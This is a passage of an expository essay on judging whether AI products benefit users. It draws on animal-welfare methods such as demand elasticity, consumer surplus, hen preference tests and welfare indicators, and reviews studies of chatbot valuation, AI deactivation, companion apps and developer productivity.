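| Price per unit | Units of A taken | Work done for A | Units of B taken | Work done for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 24 | 48 |
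| 4 | 8 | 32 | 14 | 56 |

Between the lowest and highest work requirements, the average elasticity of demand for A is ln(8/10) / ln(4/1), or about −0.16. For B it is ln(14/40) / ln(4/1), or about −0.76. Demand for A is less elastic, which suggests that A matters more. But the animal does more work for B at every requirement. At a requirement of 4, it does 56 units of work for B and 32 for A.

Consumer surplus also favours B over this range. If straight lines join the points on each demand curve, raising the price from 1 to 4 reduces the animal's surplus by 26.5 for A and 70 for B.

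The ranking could still change at higher prices. Suppose the animal keeps taking 8 units of A until the price reaches 20 and then stops, while its consumption of B falls linearly, reaching zero at a price of 10. At a starting price of 1, the total surplus is then 154.5 for A and 112 for B. A researcher who stopped at a price of 4 would know that raising the price of B hurt the animal more than raising the price of A, but not which resource the animal would be worse off losing entirely.

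Kirkden, Edwards and Broom (2003), in *A theoretical comparison of the consumer surplus and the elasticities of demand*, argue that consumer surplus is a better measure than price elasticity, partly because elasticity does not count the work the animal must do to maintain its consumption. In the example, elasticity leaves out the 56 units of work that the animal does for B.

Elasticity can also depend on how quickly an animal has had enough of something, not only on how determined it is to get it. The animal may take only ten units of A when they require the least effort because it has no use for more. Its demand would then look inelastic partly because it had little consumption to cut. The 40 units of B probably include some that the animal takes only because they require so little effort.

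Kirkden and colleagues also object that elasticity assumes each resource has a single value. The first hour of company may be worth much more than the tenth, and a researcher can calculate a separate consumer surplus for each amount. But neither price elasticity nor consumer surplus accounts for the effect of income on consumption. Income elasticity measures this effect as the percentage change in quantity for a one per cent change in income. Dawkins's experiment with shorter days used the same idea, with time as the hens' income. Kirkden and colleagues could not decide whether consumer surplus or income elasticity measured motivation more accurately.

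### From inelastic demand to suffering

Dawkins (1990) argued in *From an animal's point of view* that how much an animal will give up for something indicates how it feels, as well as how it ranks its preferences. She also argued that withholding something for which the animal has inelastic demand is very likely to make it suffer. Houston (1997), in *Demand curves and welfare*, challenged this use of demand curves. Dawkins replied in the same journal that year, and Houston answered her.

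The slope of a demand curve does not by itself show how deprivation would affect the animal. Elasticity describes how an animal responds to a resource when its price rises, whereas Dawkins's claim is about what happens when the animal cannot have the resource at all. In the example, A's elasticity is low between prices of 1 and 4, but the animal could still give up A without much trouble at a price of 5.

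A defender of Dawkins could reply that researchers should require more work for access. An animal that keeps working until it is exhausted evidently wants the resource very much, and requiring a very large amount of work comes close to depriving the animal of it. This is a good reason to test a wide range of work requirements, but it makes the reservation price and the surplus more important than the slope at any one point. It also leaves open whether a strongly motivated animal suffers when it cannot get what it wants. The cortisol measurements in mink are more direct evidence on that question.

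In practice, the choice of measure may matter less than these arguments suggest. *Using economic techniques to assess what animals value* (Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough) reports that reservation price, surplus and the two elasticities largely agreed in work with mink, although the elasticities depended on how much effort a resource initially required.

Cooper and Mason prefer the reservation price, partly because animals can change how they use a resource when entry gets harder. An animal may come half as often and stay twice as long, so a count of visits would underestimate how much it uses the resource. Sherwin and Nicol (1998), in *A demanding task*, reply that this change is informative, since an animal that stays longer has to rearrange the rest of its day. If a company charged for each conversation with a chatbot, users would probably pack more questions into fewer conversations. The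 company should record how many conversations users have and how long they last, and find out separately how much people would pay for any access at all.

### Paying people to give up a service

Many digital products are free, so researchers cannot learn much about their value from what people pay. Instead, they can ask people for the smallest payment they would accept to give up the product. This amount is called willingness to accept. Someone who gives up a paid product also saves its price, so the payment she requires measures her surplus from the product.

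MIT Sloan summarises an earlier set of online choice experiments by Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, in which the median user required $17,530 to give up search engines for a year, $8,414 to give up email and $3,648 to give up digital maps.

In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues applied the method to AI chatbots. They asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month for a sum of money. Each user saw one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers then fitted a curve to the share of users who refused each amount. The area under this curve up to $500 is the average payment users required.

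| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment required for one month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median payment required for one month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Estimated adult users in the United States | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Estimated consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The median for 2025 is uncertain, because the paper also gives it as $2.27. By either figure, half of users in 2025 would have gone without every AI chatbot for a month for less than the price of a sandwich. In 2026, half would have done so for about $11 or less. The averages are much higher because a minority of users require large payments. About 12 per cent of respondents refused even $500. Counted at exactly $500 each, they contribute $60 to the average of $124.50, nearly half of it.

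An evaluator could therefore use the same survey to claim that AI chatbots produce a large total surplus or that the typical user would give them up for a small payment. Both claims can be true, so a company that reports only the total leaves out how little money most of its customers would accept to give up access.

Frequent use was the strongest predictor of a high valuation. The median payment was about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones. People who used AI at work also required about $9 more. Some of them may value the help, but an employee whose manager expects her to use AI might demand a large payment because giving it up could endanger her job.

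Two of the same researchers, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, had earlier estimated that generative AI produced a consumer surplus of $97 billion in the United States in 2024, compared with about $7 billion in revenue for four leading companies. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes the estimate from their *Wall Street Journal* article. Collis shows the calculation in a set of slides: 82.3 million users × $98 a month × 12 months. He also reports that only 55.9 per cent of users would have refused $1 to give up AI for a month.

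Brynjolfsson and colleagues later date the same $98 average to July 2025. If the figure comes from that month's survey, the estimate for 2024 combines 2024 users with a 2025 valuation. This could make a large difference, because a smaller survey in December 2024 found a median of $0.52.

The total surplus can also grow while individual users value AI less. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the annual surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. Individual valuations had fallen slightly since March, but the number of users had grown enough to raise the total.

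### Making the payments real

People may answer carelessly when nobody will take the product away from them or pay them, a risk Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers can reduce it by making payment and loss of access depend on what people answer.

*How much is social media worth?* describes real auctions in which people bid for a payment to stop using Facebook. In a second-price auction to buy something, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding more or less than the product is worth to them. Since the participants already had Facebook, the researchers asked how much each person would need to be paid to give it up.

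*PRISM-X* (2026) uses a related method for AI. Participants talk to four assistants and bid for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then pick one assistant at random. A participant can buy that subscription for what it costs to provide, but only if she bid at least that much.

Her bid determines whether she buys the subscription but not what she pays for it. Suppose it is worth $5 a week to her. If she bids $2 and the price is $3, she misses a bargain. If she bids $8 and the price is $6, she has to pay more than it is worth to her. She therefore does best to bid $5. This makes her bid a more trustworthy measure of what she wants now, but she may still know little about how the assistant will affect her.

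Even a price measured with real money also does not establish whether access benefits the user. Some students in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiments required payment to leave a platform that they would have paid to remove from the whole campus.

### Income, substitutes and the way prices rise

The person who names the higher price doesn't always have more to lose, because a bid depends on how much money the bidder has. A wealthy person might pay $50 a month for an assistant she seldom uses, while a student who relies on it every day can afford only $10. Asking what people would accept to give it up removes the budget limit, but $50 still means more to the student. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only a weak relationship between income and valuation, so this may not have distorted their averages much.

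Income is even harder to define for animals. In *An empirical investigation of two assumptions of motivation testing in captive starlings*, Asher, Kirkden and Bateson (2009) tested whether energy works like a budget. Sixteen starlings could push open a door to reach either turf or leafy cover, and a magnet controlled how hard they had to push. Hungry birds pushed harder for both resources, although they should have pushed less hard if they were drawing on a fixed supply of energy.

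Asher and colleagues suggest that hungry birds may have been more active or may have gone through the door to look for food. If so, cutting the birds' rations changed what they wanted as well as what they could spare. Similarly, a person who loses her job has less money for an AI subscription but may want it more because she has job applications to write.

The value of a resource also depends on the alternatives. Patterson-Kane and colleagues cite an experiment in which sheep worked for heat lamps only after shearing. A sheep with a full fleece also needs warmth, but already has a way to get it. An evaluator should therefore consider which substitutes a survey leaves available. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people to give up all AI chatbots, so nobody could switch from ChatGPT to Claude. If they had asked about a single assistant, many people would probably have accepted less to give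 it up.

The way the required effort or payment rises can also affect the result. The starlings' willingness to push depended partly on how hard they had pushed the day before. A subscriber may likewise refuse to pay $20 for an assistant that was free last month, but accept the same price if it used to be $40. Asher and colleagues recommend raising the requirement gradually, then checking the results by presenting the same levels in random order.

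A barrier can also make the resource itself less attractive. Patterson-Kane and colleagues describe sows that usually preferred to give birth on soil. When the sows had to open a door to reach the soil, they still earned similar access to it, but they gave birth on concrete as often as on soil. The door may have made the soil seem less safe or reliable. Similarly, if a company limits users to 20 messages a day, some may stop bringing the system long tasks because they could run out of messages halfway through. The fall in use would then make unlimited access seem less valuable to them than it is.

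### Habit and dependence

A user may pay a lot for access because stopping is unpleasant. Someone who has written every email with an assistant for a year may have forgotten how to start one, and would find the first week without it difficult. She would keep paying even if the price rose, partly to avoid that week.

The length of the test therefore matters. Some people could postpone the tasks they use AI for by a month, but not by a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that the payment for a year without access might be more than twelve times the payment for a month. It might also be less than twelve times if people find other tools or recover old skills. An evaluator could offer to pay some users to stop using AI for one month and others to stop for six, then ask everyone who stopped how much they would pay to return.

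Dependence is the extreme case. Animals will work hard for alcohol and other drugs, but Patterson-Kane and colleagues point out that a dependent animal may not prefer being addicted to being free of the addiction. Some ordinary resources can have similar effects. Rats work for access to a running wheel, but animals with a wheel and very little food may run so much that they lose a dangerous amount of weight.

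There are early signs that attachment could increase demand for AI companions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, people who felt more distress at separation from an AI were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The association was stronger for people who had used a more relationship-seeking version of the AI. This fits a cycle in which use creates further demand, but people who already wanted companionship may have become more attached.

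Suppose a man rates his life at 7 out of 10 before he starts using a companion app. A year later he rates it at 5, and the rating would fall to 2 if he lost the app. He might pay a great deal to avoid that fall, even though he was better off before he started. His reservation price measures the drop from 5 to 2, and an evaluator would need his original rating to detect the earlier drop from 7 to 5.

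### What a price can establish

If a user gives up a lot to keep access in a well-designed test, she was strongly motivated to keep it under the conditions of that test, and wasn't using the system only because it was free and close at hand. An evaluator can also compare what she would give up for the assistant with what she would give up for something familiar, such as email. Without such a comparison, a number of lever presses or dollars has no clear meaning, because it depends partly on the apparatus or the wording of the offer.

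We can't tell from the price why a user wants to keep access. She may enjoy the assistant, need it for work or dread the first week without it. Seven years after the mink experiment, Patterson-Kane and colleagues considered the general rule that resources animals work hard for improve their overall welfare still untested. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly concede that their dollar figures leave out effects such as "digital addiction" and the loss or gain of expertise.

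A low price doesn't prove that the benefit is small, either. Suppose an assistant checks a patient's prescriptions for dangerous combinations and warns her doctor directly. If she doesn't know about the warnings, she might give up the assistant for $5, even if one of them had kept her out of hospital.

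## Compare choices with separate measures of wellbeing

Someone who would give up a lot to keep a system wants it strongly, but she may not be better off with it. An evaluator can check by measuring her wellbeing separately. If individuals choose what is good for them, those in the conditions they prefer should do better on measures that do not depend on choice, such as health, stress or mood. Researchers call these measures welfare indicators. Mason and colleagues used one when they measured cortisol in mink.

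When choices and indicators agree, each makes the other more credible. When they disagree, either could be wrong.

### Hens in the housing they preferred

For about 30 years, researchers mostly studied animals' choices separately from their bodies and behaviour. Nicol, Caplen and colleagues (2009) combined the two in *Associations between welfare indicators and environmental choice in laying hens*. They housed 60 hens in three environments over 40 weeks and compared the environments two at a time. For each pair, they recorded more than 100 responses from every hen and tested which environment she chose.

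The analysis made use of the hens' different preferences about their environment. Suppose one hen prefers pen A, another prefers pen B, and each has a lower body temperature in the pen she prefers. Both hens are evidence that a lower temperature is associated with being in a preferred place. A simple comparison of the two pens would have missed this, because the hens' opposite temperature differences would have cancelled out.

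In the environments they chose, hens had lower body temperature and blood glucose, reacted less to new things, digested their feed better and groomed themselves more. They also had a lower ratio of heterophils to lymphocytes (two kinds of white blood cell), which rises under stress. But many indicators of wellbeing that researchers had believed valid were not associated with choice.

Careless choosing is unlikely to explain those failures. Nicol (2023), in *The Gordon Memorial Lecture*, says that the hens usually picked the same environment at least five times out of six. They were also more likely than chance to be consistent, choosing A over C if they preferred A to B and B to C. Nicol treats a hen's preference as a possible gold standard for welfare, since only the hen can tell us what matters to her. On that view, an indicator unrelated to hens' choices is probably a bad one. Someone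 who thinks welfare is mainly about health could equally conclude that hens disregard some aspects of their health when they choose.

### Testing whether a hen is optimistic

People with depression tend to interpret uncertain situations negatively. Animal researchers use the same idea to measure mood in the judgement bias test. They train an animal to expect something good after one signal and something bad after another, then present signals in between. An animal that responds as if the good outcome were coming counts as more optimistic.

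Paul, Browne and colleagues compared this test with preferences and many other indicators in *Assessing animal welfare* (2022). They randomly assigned 60 hens to one of two kinds of housing. One had features that most hens prefer, including wood shavings, a dust bath, high perches and treats such as sweetcorn. The other was half as long and had a wire floor, a low perch, four hours of white noise a day and mild scares such as recorded barking.

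At the end, each hen chose seven times between a pen like her own and the intermediate kind she had lived in at the start. Of the hens in the better housing, 73 per cent preferred their own kind of pen, compared with 25 per cent of those in the worse housing. The researchers could therefore ask both whether hens did better in housing that most hens prefer and whether they did better in housing that they themselves preferred.

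For the judgement bias test, the researchers trained 24 of the hens with orange circles. Pecking one shade earned a mealworm, and pecking another brought a puff of air. They then counted the hens' pecks at shades in between.

| Measure | Hens in housing most hens prefer | Hens in housing they themselves preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging on the ground | More after 6 and 24 weeks | More after 6 weeks only |
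| Water in droppings (rises with stress) | Less after 6 and 24 weeks | No clear difference |
| Pulse while handled, at the end | 309 beats a minute, against 330 | 309 beats a minute, against 329 |
| Blood glucose | No clear difference | Lower after 6 weeks only |
| Corticosterone (a stress hormone) and white-cell ratio | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Density of leg bone, at the end | Higher | No clear difference |
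| Pecks at the in-between shades | No clear difference | More after 6 weeks only |

The measures only partly agreed. The white-cell ratio, which had been associated with choice in 2009, was not linked to either kind of preference. Paul and colleagues suggest that the worse housing in their experiment may not have been bad enough to affect some indicators. In the earlier experiment, some hens had lived on wire without a perch or a nest box.

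Some of the agreement could also be luck. The researchers made 168 comparisons between preferences and indicators other than judgement bias, and about eight would have looked significant by chance even if none of the differences were real. Under the stricter of their two corrections, the differences in foraging, droppings and blood glucose remain significant, but those in pulse and bone density do not. The difference in optimism is not significant under either correction. The foraging result may also reflect the floor more than the hens' mood, because a hen can scratch in shavings more easily than on wire.

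The results for individual preference have a further problem, because the researchers assigned hens to pens at random but could not assign their preferences. They can therefore attribute differences between the two kinds of housing to the housing, but a healthy hen might come to like wherever she lives, in which case her wellbeing would explain her preference. Similarly, if a survey found that satisfied users of an assistant were happier than dissatisfied ones, their happiness might explain their satisfaction.

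### Why no measure can serve as the ground truth

Paul and colleagues argue that animal welfare research may have no ground truth, meaning a measure reliable enough to check all the others against. They compare their method to finding a position on a map by taking compass bearings on three landmarks. The walker knows where she is if the lines cross at one point, but only roughly if the map or the bearings are slightly wrong.

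Choices can reflect familiarity or a wish to check on the other pen. Physiological measures also respond to things other than welfare. The treats in the better housing could have raised blood glucose and hidden a reduction in stress. Judgement bias may fade as an animal gets used to its surroundings, just as people who win a lottery or become disabled often return close to their earlier mood. That would fit the hens' brief difference in optimism, but the difference was too uncertain to be strong evidence for this explanation.

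Earlier judgement bias tests on chickens also gave mixed results. Chickens seemed more optimistic in a warm room, which they preferred, than in a cold one, but hens in enriched pens were no more optimistic than hens in basic ones. Nicol now describes optimism in hens as an individual trait with only a weak link to preference.

Researchers also risk circular reasoning because they increasingly validate welfare indicators by checking whether animals prefer the conditions that improve them. An indicator that passes this check is useful on farms, where preference tests are impractical, but its later agreement with preferences is not independent evidence that preferences track welfare. A software company would make the same mistake if it tested 50 wellbeing survey questions, kept the five that best predicted retention, and then used them to conclude that retention predicts wellbeing.

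People can report how they feel, but a questionnaire captures only what they have noticed about the topics it covers. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) raises the possibility that someone who sees less of other people because of AI could become worse at connecting with them, even though she does not feel lonely yet. A loneliness scale would not detect this decline.

### Lame chickens and a painkiller

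In at least one case, choice seems to have revealed a state that observers could not see directly. Broilers, which are chickens raised for meat, often go lame. Anyone can see the limp, but it could come from a painless mechanical fault in the leg.

Danbury et al. (2000), in *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, offered lame and sound broilers from commercial flocks two feeds at once, one of which contained carprofen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller. Lame birds ate significantly more of the drugged feed than sound birds did, and the drugged share of their diet increased with the severity of their lameness. In a preliminary study, lame birds' walking improved more at higher doses.

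The share is more informative than the amount, because if lame birds had just been hungrier, they would have eaten more of both feeds. A pleasant taste would also have attracted birds that weren't lame. Most likely, the lame birds were in pain and learned which feed relieved it.

*Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens* supports this with a separate experiment. Lame birds took about 34 seconds to get through an obstacle course without carprofen and 18 seconds with it. Birds that weren't lame took about 11 seconds with or without it, so the drug probably helped the lame birds by relieving pain rather than by making them livelier.

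*Self-administration of an analgesic does not alleviate pain in beak trimmed chickens* (Freire, Glatz and Hinch, 2008) reports a negative result from a later test of self-medication. It studied 80 young hens that had part of their beaks removed at one day old, a routine practice to reduce cannibalism. The birds and the injury differed from those in the broiler experiment, so this was not a repeat of it. Negative results are also harder to interpret. The hens may no longer have been in pain, carprofen may not relieve that kind of pain, or the birds may not have connected the feed with the relief. Similarly, a person may ignore a useful feature of an assistant because she has not worked out what it does for her.

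In the broiler study, the lamest birds ate the most feed containing carprofen. Someone who knew only how much of it each bird ate and how well the bird walked might conclude that the drug causes lameness, even though it was helping the birds. Comparisons between heavy and light users of AI have the same weakness whenever people choose how much they use it.

### Wanting something without liking it

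People may have a strong and lasting preference for something that brings them little pleasure. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, distinguishes wanting, the drive to obtain something, from liking, the pleasure of having it. The two usually occur together, so his research group looked for ways to change one without the other.

Researchers measured liking by watching rats' faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. The researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical nerve cells use to signal to one another, in some rats' brains. These rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they licked their lips as much as before when sugar touched their tongues. They still seemed to like sugar but no longer wanted it enough to eat it.

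By contrast, mice with unusually high dopamine ran more eagerly towards a sweet reward than ordinary mice did, but their faces showed no sign of extra pleasure. Berridge and Terry Robinson used the distinction to explain addiction. They proposed that repeated drug use makes the brain's wanting system more sensitive, so an addict can crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more.

Lip-licking is only a proxy for pleasure, and neuroscientists still argue about how much dopamine drives wanting and how much it drives learning. But the experiments are a serious problem for using choice as a measure of enjoyment. Preference and demand tests record what an animal goes after, and in these rodents that changed without a change in the signs of pleasure.

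An evaluator can look for the same separation between wanting and enjoyment in people by asking users of a companion app to rate how much they want to open it before a session and how much they enjoyed it afterwards. If a user's first rating climbs over several months while the second stays flat, their growing desire to open the app is poor evidence that it satisfies them. De Freitas and colleagues found something similar within a single session, when a hint at one more message kept people talking without increasing their enjoyment.

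### Trials that measured use and wellbeing together

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that OpenAI and MIT ran together. The researchers assigned 981 people to different ways of communicating with a ChatGPT-like assistant and different types of conversation. MIT Media Lab lists the outcomes as loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

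Neither the mode of communication nor the type of conversation had a main effect on these outcomes, but people who chose to use the assistant more had worse outcomes. The researchers randomised the versions of the assistant and not the amount of use, so this result doesn't show that heavy use harms people. People whose lives were going badly may have talked to the assistant more, just as the lamest chickens ate the most painkiller. The trial also didn't compare having a chatbot with having none.

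In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues had people talk to either a relationship-seeking or a relationship-avoiding chatbot over 20 daily sessions. The conversations were either emotional or political. Participants gave their opinion of the model throughout, so the researchers could follow how its appeal changed as people got used to it.

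According to *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, this trial found limited evidence of any change in psychological wellbeing, and so did the three-week trial in which Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots. People clearly prefer some versions of a chatbot to others, but their wellbeing has differed little between versions over a few weeks. The choice of version may matter little to people's lives, or a few weeks may be too short for questionnaires about life in general to detect an effect.

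Longer studies lose more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking with artificial characters, for about a year. It found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. Of the 1,182 users who answered the first survey, only 439 answered the second, and 108 of those no longer used chatbots.

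The researchers counted these 108 as having zero use, which is better than leaving them out. Results were consistent when they analysed only the 331 who still used chatbots. They applied a statistical correction for the 743 people who never came back, but it depends on assumptions about why they left. If many had made friends and lost interest in both the app and the survey, the study would have missed some of the best outcomes. The study also cannot show that the app lowered anyone's wellbeing, because users chose how much companionship to seek.

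AI products can improve some measures of wellbeing. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app. Over a semester, the app increased mindfulness and flourishing but had no effect on depression, anxiety or stress. The participants were not clinically unwell at the start, so they may have had little room to improve on those three measures. When asked after six weeks what the app had been like, 58 per cent of participants described better overall wellbeing. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gains could come from participants feeling supported or guessing the study's hypothesis.

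### Paying people to stop

Most people who use AI already do so habitually, so an evaluator can learn more by taking the product away from a random group of them than by introducing it to newcomers. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, provides a model. The researchers paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those users spent more time with friends and family, and their reported wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, but they also knew less about the news.

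The people who stopped using Facebook had demanded money to do so, but they felt slightly better without it. Afterwards, they used it less and put a lower price on it. An economist who had measured only the original price would have overestimated what Facebook was worth to them, at least by their own later judgement.

The group later repeated the method on a much larger scale. Roya News' *36,000 people take part in study on social media break experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people stayed off Facebook or Instagram for up to six weeks and reported better emotional wellbeing, by about 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. These effects are very small for an individual, and a study of a few hundred people would probably have been too small to detect them.

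*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* applied the same method to ChatGPT users, who gave up AI for one day or two weeks. All the participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for productivity. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI assistants while they were supposed to abstain. The researchers also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from other devices.

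| Outcome | Two weeks without AI, compared with one day (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 |
| Loneliness two weeks after access returned | −0.16 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| Frequency of meeting people in person | +0.18 |
| Mood and general psychological wellbeing | No clear difference |
| Daily time spent working | No clear difference |

A fall in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations is small. After such a fall, a person of average loneliness would be less lonely than about 54 per cent of people. But these people had been using ChatGPT every day by choice, mostly for practical tasks, and their use gave no sign that stopping would make them less lonely.

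Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues when they would otherwise have asked an assistant. A user may never notice the loss of such conversations, because nothing reminds her of a phone call she did not make. This explanation is plausible but probably applies to only part of the group. About 42 per cent of written answers from people in the two-week group described better social interactions, and about as many described little or no change.

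Stopping AI use reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the time people usually spent on AI each day made no difference to the size of the reduction. If that pattern holds up, a company could not find the users most affected by looking for the longest daily sessions.

In the trial, 14 per cent of the two-week group dropped out, compared with 26 per cent of the one-day group, perhaps because people in the two-week group stood to receive an $80 bonus and the others less than $6. The trial overstated the benefit of stopping if the least lonely members of the one-day group were the most likely to leave, and understated it if the loneliest were. The researchers got similar estimates after adjusting for who had left, but they could adjust only for differences they had measured. Among those who finished, 19 per cent of the two-week group had broken the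 rules, compared with 8 per cent of the one-day group.

Participants also knew which group they were in, and some may have expected two weeks without AI to be good for them. The follow-up is a reason to treat their self-reports with caution. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group reported less AI use than the other group, but the ChatGPT records of the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference between the groups.

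None of this shows that the participants would be better off without AI. They worked about as long as before, but the researchers did not measure how much the participants got done. A participant who felt less lonely may also have written a worse job application. An evaluator who counts feelings and the success of a user's projects needs to measure both.

Another design could connect these effects more closely to choice. The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* describes a study in which participants first face a block on AI that they can bypass, and then one that they cannot. Researchers could see when people want AI enough to bypass the first block, and how their thinking, productivity and stress change under the second.

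### Feeling faster and being faster

For tools that people use at work, an evaluator can often compare the benefit users feel with how long their work takes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

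The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer with AI. The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent, but even a 2 per cent slowdown would be far from the 20 per cent saving they believed they had made.

This is now a historical result about early 2025 tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a new experiment that METR began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals included no change, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

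Some developers refused to take part, although the study paid $50 an hour for work on tasks they chose themselves. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Lower pay probably also discouraged some people, since $50 was a third of the original hourly rate.

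Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her two hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so it saves her a quarter of her time overall. If she submits to the trial only the five tasks she wouldn't mind doing by hand, and these are the ones where AI doesn't help, the trial will find no benefit.

The refusals are good evidence that developers wanted the tools, but weaker evidence that the tools made them faster, since the developers in the first trial also believed that AI was speeding them up. Developers may also want the tools for reasons other than speed. Two hours of checking an assistant's work may be less tiring than an hour and a half of writing code, and a developer who has more energy at the end of the day has benefited even if the work took longer. An evaluator should therefore measure effort and enjoyment as well as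 time.

In surveys, users still report large benefits. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. The difference makes sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even if the dashboard matters little to her project.

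Respondents to METR's survey estimated that they would give up a median of 29 per cent of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR regards this as weak evidence, partly because nobody had to pay and because employers get much of the value of the work. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. The researchers also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. Two had public work to inspect, and the researchers were confident that both had claimed too much.

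Researchers can avoid the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same one. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. A randomly chosen group used Claude Fable 5, and the rest used the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had some AI, so nobody had to work by hand, but this also means the study measured the benefit of a better model and not the benefit of having AI at all.

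A gain for the person who uses the tool can create work for someone else. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both coding assistants and more independent AI agents made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which colleagues check changes before the firm accepts them. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and more of the changes needed revision.

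A programmer could be right that a coding agent makes her faster, and have good reason to keep using it, while the colleagues who review its code spend hours correcting it. Her employer should measure the time from the start of a task to the accepted change, including the reviewers' hours, and ask both the programmer and the reviewers whether they want to keep the agent.

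## Look for costs that arrive after the choice

A programmer's choice to use a coding agent can leave extra work for the colleagues who review its code. Using a system can also harm the user herself, but the harm may appear weeks later, when nothing in the log connects it to her visit. Duncan's argument about trap-nests is the classic objection to assuming that a user would stop returning to a system that hurt her.

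### Why a hen goes back into the trap

Duncan argued that hens may keep entering trap-nests because they want a nest at that moment, not because they accept being held for hours afterwards. One objection is that a hen that has spent forty mornings in the trap ought to know what will happen. Animals do learn to anticipate unpleasant events. Fraser and Matthews describe an experiment in which Rushen trained sheep to walk along a runway to a pen, where he restrained them. Some also received a pulsed electric current that immobilised them, which some vets had claimed made restraint less distressing. Over repeated trials, these sheep became harder to move along the runway than the others, a difference that the first trial alone would not have shown.

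The sheep had an easier lesson to learn, because the runway led to only one place and the current came at the end of it. A hen that enters a trap-nest first gets what she came for, and the unpleasant part begins only when she has laid her egg and wants to leave. Animals generally learn best when a consequence follows within seconds. Illness after eating is the best-known exception, since rats can learn to avoid a flavour even if they fall ill hours later. So animals can sometimes learn despite a long delay, but they need a cue that they readily connect with the consequence.

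A researcher could test the reply by offering each hen two nests of different colours, only one of which traps her. If she learned to use the other, her earlier visits to the trap would have shown only that she had no better nest. If she kept using both, she might not mind the trap or might not have connected it with its colour. The researcher could then shut her in the trap-nest on afternoons when she had no egg to lay, so that the unpleasant part came at once. If she began to avoid that colour, the delay had probably kept her from connecting the trap with its colour.

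### Harms that a chooser cannot sense or trace

Delay is only one reason an animal may keep choosing something that harms it. Some animals, like the fish that fail to avoid phenol, presumably cannot detect the harm. Rats quickly learn to avoid a poisoned food if it has a distinctive flavour, but not if only its colour or pellet size sets it apart. They can presumably see the pellets and feel the illness, but they do not readily connect the two.

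Fraser and Matthews suggest that the best safeguard is to study choices that the species evolved to make and that the individual is used to making. Few choices fit that description less well than whether to let a chatbot write a difficult email. People can read warnings, compare notes and reason about next year, so they have defences that hens lack. But an evaluator should check whether those defences work against the particular harm, by asking three questions:

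1. Can the user notice the harm?
2. Can she trace it to the system?
3. Can she weigh it at the moment of use?

If all three answers are yes, her continued use is reasonable evidence that she accepts the cost. If any answer is no, she may keep coming back for the same reason as the hen, the fish or the rat.

### Students who learned less without noticing

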